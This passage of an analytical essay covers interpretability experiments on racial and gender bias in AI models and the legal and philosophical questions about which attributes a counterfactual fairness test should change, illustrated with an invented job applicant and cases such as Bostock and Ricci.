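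The effect grew with the strength of the trained layers' output, from 1.7 points at 30 per cent of full strength to 5.5 points at 60 per cent and 9.2 points at full strength. To locate the effect, Azizi and colleagues used an interchange intervention, giving the crime prompt only to the last two cross-attention layers and "the person" to the others. This reproduced 93 per cent of the effect. Swapping the two prompts removed 91 per cent of it.

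The text encoder alone didn't place crime words closer to "Black" than it placed occupation words, and "criminal" and "thief" never appeared in the training captions. This is good evidence that the association enters through the trained steering layers. Those layers still rely on the vision model, which already represents perceived race, so neither part necessarily contains the whole association.

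Azizi and colleagues also asked the model to pick "the man" from grids of four women. In the synthetic pictures, it chose the Black woman 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. To check whether this was because she looked more masculine, they adjusted for hair length, background brightness and another model's masculinity score. The odds of choosing her were still 7.6 times as high as for the other women, but only twice as high with real faces. Part of the larger figure may come from how the image generator draws Black women.

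Directing the model's attention elsewhere didn't remove race from its representation. With the prompt "the face", a linear classifier's score for predicting race from the model's summary of the image rose from 0.61 to 0.64. Prompts about the background lowered the score, but never to chance. A model can therefore stop pointing at people of one race and still encode everyone's race.

### Appearance, identity and social position

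People in generated images have no race or gender of their own. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that their generated faces have no gender identity, only an appearance that viewers perceive as male or female, as they do with the *Venus de Milo*. Azizi and colleagues note that their labels record how annotators perceived people, or what a generator's prompt requested, not how anyone identifies.

An experiment with pictures is closest to Greiner and Rubin's account, in which the treatment is perceived race. It can show how a system responds to a face that people perceive as Black. A generated face has no ancestry, schooling or history of being turned down for jobs, so if race is a bundle that includes these things, the generator can vary only the visible parts. The generator can add signs of social position, such as an expensive house, but viewers may read those signs differently depending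 on the owner's apparent race.

Azizi and colleagues retrain SteerViT to answer requests based on visible traits and refuse those based on traits that aren't visible. They count perceived race as visible, so their version answers a request for "the Black person" and refuses "the criminal" and "the Muslim". But the two people who rated EquiSteer's pictures disagreed about race in about one picture in five, so even perceived race can't always be determined from a picture.

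## Which associations should change with the attribute

A generated picture shows only the visible parts of race or gender. A résumé or medical record also lists schools, jobs or illnesses, so anyone who changes the attribute has to decide which of these should change with it.

Consider an invented applicant, Denise, who is applying for a programming job. Her cover letter mentions that she is Black, and she graduated from a historically Black college. A model scores the applicants, and the employer interviews everyone with at least 70 points. Denise gets 66. Suppose a white applicant with the same grades from a mostly white college would get more points for three reasons:

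- The model adds 1 point for being white, whatever else the application contains.
- It adds 2 points because it wrongly treats historically Black colleges as having easier courses.
- It adds 3 points because the other college's degree includes a database course that is useful for the job. Denise's college doesn't offer the course, because the state underfunded the college for decades.

Whether Denise would have gotten an interview if she had been white depends on which of these points we change. There are four main positions:

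| What to change | New score | Interview? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the category "Black" | 67 | No | No discrimination |
| Race and everything associated with it | 72 | Yes | Discrimination |
| Race and whatever matters for the purpose of the test | 69 or 72 | No or yes | Depends on whether the employer may count the missing course |
| Only the college named on the résumé | 71 | Yes | The college mattered, with no claim about race |

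### What the "but for" test leaves open

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers from treating someone worse "because of" race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) explained that an outcome happens because of race or sex if it would not have happened without it. To test this, a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

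An outcome can have several but-for causes. If a car crash happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, each mistake was a but-for cause. An employer therefore can't avoid liability by pointing to another factor that contributed. Since 1991, employees have also been able to win by showing that race or sex was a "motivating factor", sometimes even when it wasn't a but-for cause. The 1 point for being white could matter under this rule, although it wouldn't have gotten Denise an interview.

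The Court also held that Title VII protects individuals rather than groups. An employer who fires Hannah for not being feminine enough and Bob for not being masculine enough has discriminated twice, even if men and women as groups fare equally well. Equal interview rates therefore don't clear a model whose individual decisions still change with the applicant's name, as they did after Nguyen and Tan's race averaging.

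In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022) argue that the but-for test can't define discrimination, because it doesn't specify what to hold fixed. They compare it to asking whether a glass would have shattered if you hadn't dropped it. The answer is no if you would have held on to it, but yes if you would have thrown it at the wall. In *Bostock*, one side held fixed the fired man's attraction to men, while the other side held fixed his attraction to his own sex. Both describe the same fact, and nothing about causation favors either description.

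Courts avoid this problem in accident cases because they already know what the defendant should have done. If someone drives at 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone and hits a child, the court compares that speed with 25, not 70. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann want courts to treat discrimination the same way. A court would first decide whether a policy is discriminatory, for instance because it acts on harmful stereotypes about a group, and then ask whether that policy caused the loss. In Denise's case, the court would have to decide whether an employer may mark her down for the missing course before it could use the model's scores to reach a verdict.

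### Changing only the category

The narrowest position is that we should change only whether the model treats Denise as Black and hold everything else fixed, including what it associates with her college. If her score then rises, her education can't explain the increase. This test is also easier to attempt with a model than with an employer.

But much discrimination depends on what people assume about a group. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an employer that made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. If we changed an employee's sex but not how long the employer expected her to live, her payments would stay the same, so the narrow test wouldn't detect discrimination. The Court found sex discrimination, even though the generalization was accurate and the employer wasn't hostile to women.

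The narrow test could also pass a model that penalizes proxies for gender. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a résumé screener at Amazon that didn't distinguish between male and female applicants. Amazon had hired very few engineers from women's colleges, and the model learned to mark down applications that mentioned those colleges. Changing only the applicant's sex would not have changed the model's rating.

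Anyone who thinks race includes a person's social position would also say that this test leaves out much of race.

### Changing everything associated with it

The opposite position is that the college and everything the model infers from it should change with race, because they are part of race or of how the model represents it. Mossé and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ian Haney-López, who defines race as a combination of chance (ancestry and appearance), context (the social setting) and choice (the decisions of daily life). Choosing a historically Black college is one such decision. Mossé and colleagues add that even a white student who attends one makes a choice with racial meaning, although it doesn't change the student's race.

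This position includes associations that the narrow one misses, but it's hard to say which associations it should exclude. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) says that race in the United States is linked to how people walk and talk and to their taste in art and music. If all of these associations change with race, almost any difference in how a model treats two people could count as an effect of race, including differences that nobody objects to.

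It also matters whether we include the model's own associations or facts about society. The belief that Denise's courses were easier exists only in the model, while the missing database course is a fact about her college. A vector built from the model's associations should contain the false belief, but it would contain the missing course only if the model had learned about it. A vector built from facts about society might contain the missing course and leave out the false belief. Using the model's associations suits an audit of one model. Using facts about society makes it easier to compare models, since the list of associations stays the same, but it can miss a prejudice that only one of them has.

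### Letting the purpose decide

A third position is that which associations should change depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to detect unequal treatment in hiring, we should change the false belief about easy courses and hold fixed the skills that the employer may legitimately consider. Denise's score then becomes 69, and she still doesn't get an interview.

A rule suggested by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman could lead to a different result. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, she argues that when a government uses sex to predict another trait, courts should ask why sex predicts it. If the likely reason is an earlier injustice, they should presume that the government may not use sex in this way. One could extend her principle to Denise, though it isn't about private employers or college courses. Denise's college lacks the course because the state underfunded it, so marking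 her down for it adds to the original injustice. If we change the course too, she gets 72 points and an interview.

The employer has a good reply if the job requires knowing databases, but a weaker one if the model only infers from the college's name that Denise doesn't know them, since she may have learned about them elsewhere.

An employer who wants to prevent discrimination, rather than detect it, can remove a model's assumption about easy courses because it's false, without deciding whether the assumption is part of race. The employer can also keep the model's knowledge of databases. A vector that mixes race with other irrelevant features may therefore work well for preventing discrimination, even if using it to test for discrimination would be misleading.

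People who want varied images usually want to see people of different races in the same role. Someone who asks for pictures of successful men with their houses probably wants the men to vary in race without the houses getting cheaper. But changing only skin color wouldn't be enough, because faces and hair also differ by race.

Doctors need some correlates of race and sex. Kasirzadeh and Smart mention prostate cancer screening as a widely accepted use of a protected attribute, though they don't endorse such uses. Ahsan and Wallace's race latent was linked to high blood pressure in pregnancy, which can matter to a patient's care, but also to supposed belligerence, which looks like prejudice.

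Even a correlate that seems relevant can be the wrong thing to hold fixed. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a tool that US health systems applied to about 200 million people a year to decide who should get extra care. The tool used expected medical costs to measure how sick a patient would be. Black patients usually spent less because they faced more barriers to care, so the tool underestimated their needs. Of the patients it selected, 17.7 per cent were Black, and correcting the bias would have raised the share to 46.5 per cent. A test for this bias should compare Black and white patients who are equally sick, because a test that compared patients with the same expected costs might find that the tool treated them equally.

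The main danger of letting the purpose decide is that someone may choose the purpose after seeing the results. An employer could start claiming that database courses matter only when it needs to explain Denise's score. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing down what they will hold fixed, and why, before they run the test. This won't resolve a disagreement about what the employer owes Denise.

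### Naming the cue

The most cautious position is to report only what changed, without using the word "race". Replacing Denise's college with a mostly white one, while her cover letter still says that she is Black, adds 5 points and gets her an interview. A researcher would report that changing the college changed the answer. In a steering experiment, the researcher might write, "We moved the activations from the average for sentences with 'he' towards the average for sentences with 'she'." Anyone can check these claims without a theory of race or gender.

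But Denise wants to know whether she lost the interview because of her race, and she can't learn that from this report. An employer also can't escape liability for discrimination by describing the cause as something else. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court discussed an earlier case in which a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. The company could accurately have called this a policy about motherhood, but it was still sex discrimination.

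A college differs from motherhood because people of any race can attend it. The Court gives the related example of a form with a single box for applicants who are Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who checks the box violates Title VII, even without learning any applicant's race or religion. But applicants need to know their race or religion to fill in the box, whereas a white graduate of Denise's college would list the same college as she does.

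According to Banks and colleagues, the Supreme Court defines racial classification so narrowly that relying on features correlated with race would probably not count. Denise might then need a disparate impact claim, which challenges a neutral practice because it disproportionately excludes a group without sufficient justification. The Court first accepted such claims under Title VII in 1971, in a case about employment tests and high school diplomas. A precise description of the cue would help her by identifying the practice she is challenging.

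### Whether editing by race is itself discrimination

An employer who finds that a model disadvantages Black applicants might edit the model's representation of race. A white applicant who then loses an interview could claim that the employer discriminated by making the edit.

Banks and colleagues think recent Supreme Court decisions could support that claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than Black ones. The Court ruled for the firefighters who sued, one of them Hispanic and the rest white. By the same reasoning, an employer who retrains a model to narrow a racial gap may be making a decision because of race. *Ricci* may not extend that far, since many candidates had spent months preparing before the city discarded their scores.

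Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". In the university admissions cases they discuss, courts increasingly required institutions to consider each applicant individually and rejected fixed numerical weights for race. A vector that raises Black applicants' scores by a set amount closely resembles such a weight. Ho and Xiang saw a possible legal defense for these methods in cases about government contracts, where, as Stanford HAI reports, courts had long permitted explicit racial preferences. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions has probably made that defense harder to use.

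In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim disagrees with this starting point and argues that one should first ask whether a change to an algorithm discriminates against anyone. No single correct model exists before a designer thinks about race. Several models may predict equally well but give different results for the same applicant, so a white applicant isn't necessarily entitled to the result of any particular one. Kim says that some changes, such as fixing flaws in the data, aren't discrimination. She considers the law uncertain when a model uses race while making a prediction, but she sees strong arguments that some of these methods are also lawful.

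Kim doesn't discuss steering, but her distinction suggests that edits may differ in legal standing. Adding a vector only for Black applicants treats people differently according to race. Clamping moves every applicant's activation to the same neutral point, and the employer doesn't need to know anyone's race, so it looks more like removing a source of bias. An opponent could reply that clamping still uses race at the moment of decision, because the amount it moves each activation depends on the race that activation indicates.

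An edit could also reduce an advantage for Black applicants, as clamping did in Karvonen and Marks's work. Someone who objects to any racial preference might welcome that result but would still have to explain why this use of a race vector is acceptable when others aren't.

The legal risk grew in 2026. In April, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* sharply limited when the Voting Rights Act justifies drawing districts with race in mind. Banks and colleagues think the ruling's logic would allow employers to take race into account only to counter intentional discrimination, though they oppose this reading of the Constitution. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in an opinion that doesn't bind courts, that federal guidance on disparate impact in employment is unconstitutional because it pressures employers into race-based decisions.

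The Justice Department (2026) has also joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to the complaint, as quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the law effectively makes developers use race and sex when they build their models. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that enforcement is on hold and that a compromise bill would delay the law until January 2027.

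These disputes are mainly about systems that make real decisions. A researcher who steers a copy of a model to look for bias doesn't accept or reject anyone. Kim points out that institutions routinely collect data about race without legal trouble, and that nobody can find or remove racial bias without such data. An employer may therefore face less legal risk when it tests a model than when it acts on the results.

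### People who don't fit two values

All of these positions depend on knowing which categories to compare. Cyberey and colleagues' vectors, for example, run only from white to Black or from masculine to feminine. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Hanna and colleagues object to treating race as a simple variable. As Kasirzadeh and Smart summarize the argument, race has many dimensions, and people who build these systems should ask who is doing the categorizing and for what purpose.

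Mossé and colleagues note that a person's racial classification can change with location, and that societies classify intersex people differently. A vector made from American texts may therefore reflect American categories even when it is used in other countries.

A two-valued vector can also miss unfair treatment of people who belong to neither group. On the graph paper, the neutral point between "he" and "she" is (3, 3). If a résumé that says the applicant is nonbinary lands at (2, 5), it has the same position along the arrow (4, 2) as the neutral point, because being 1 unit further left cancels out being 2 units higher. Clamping leaves it at (2, 5), so later layers can still distinguish this applicant from someone whose gender the résumé doesn't mention. If the model treats nonbinary applicants worse, the edit won't help them, and an audit that moves only from "he" to "she" won't detect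 the problem. A vector from white to Black could similarly miss unfair treatment of an applicant with one Black and one white parent.

Banks and colleagues also warn that a model that uses thousands of features may sort people into groups that no law names and nobody chose in advance. Some of these groups will largely match racial groups, while others will only resemble them. A vector built from two familiar categories could miss a group that the model consistently treats worse.

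One can reply that every test needs a manageable number of categories, and that a simplification does little harm if researchers state it and don't claim more than they tested. *Bostock* is an example. The two sides disagreed about whether "sex" in the 1964 law meant only biological sex. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that it did, but its conclusion that firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination didn't depend on that assumption.

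A steering experiment can meet the same standard if its claim is narrow enough. "The model favors women over men" can be true however it treats nonbinary applicants. To claim that the model treats people equally regardless of gender, a researcher would need to compare résumés that state a nonbinary gender with those that state "man", "woman" or no gender, and check each difference separately. A developer who applies the edit to real applicants has more reason to do this than a researcher who only reports a result, because some of those applicants will be nonbinary or multiracial.
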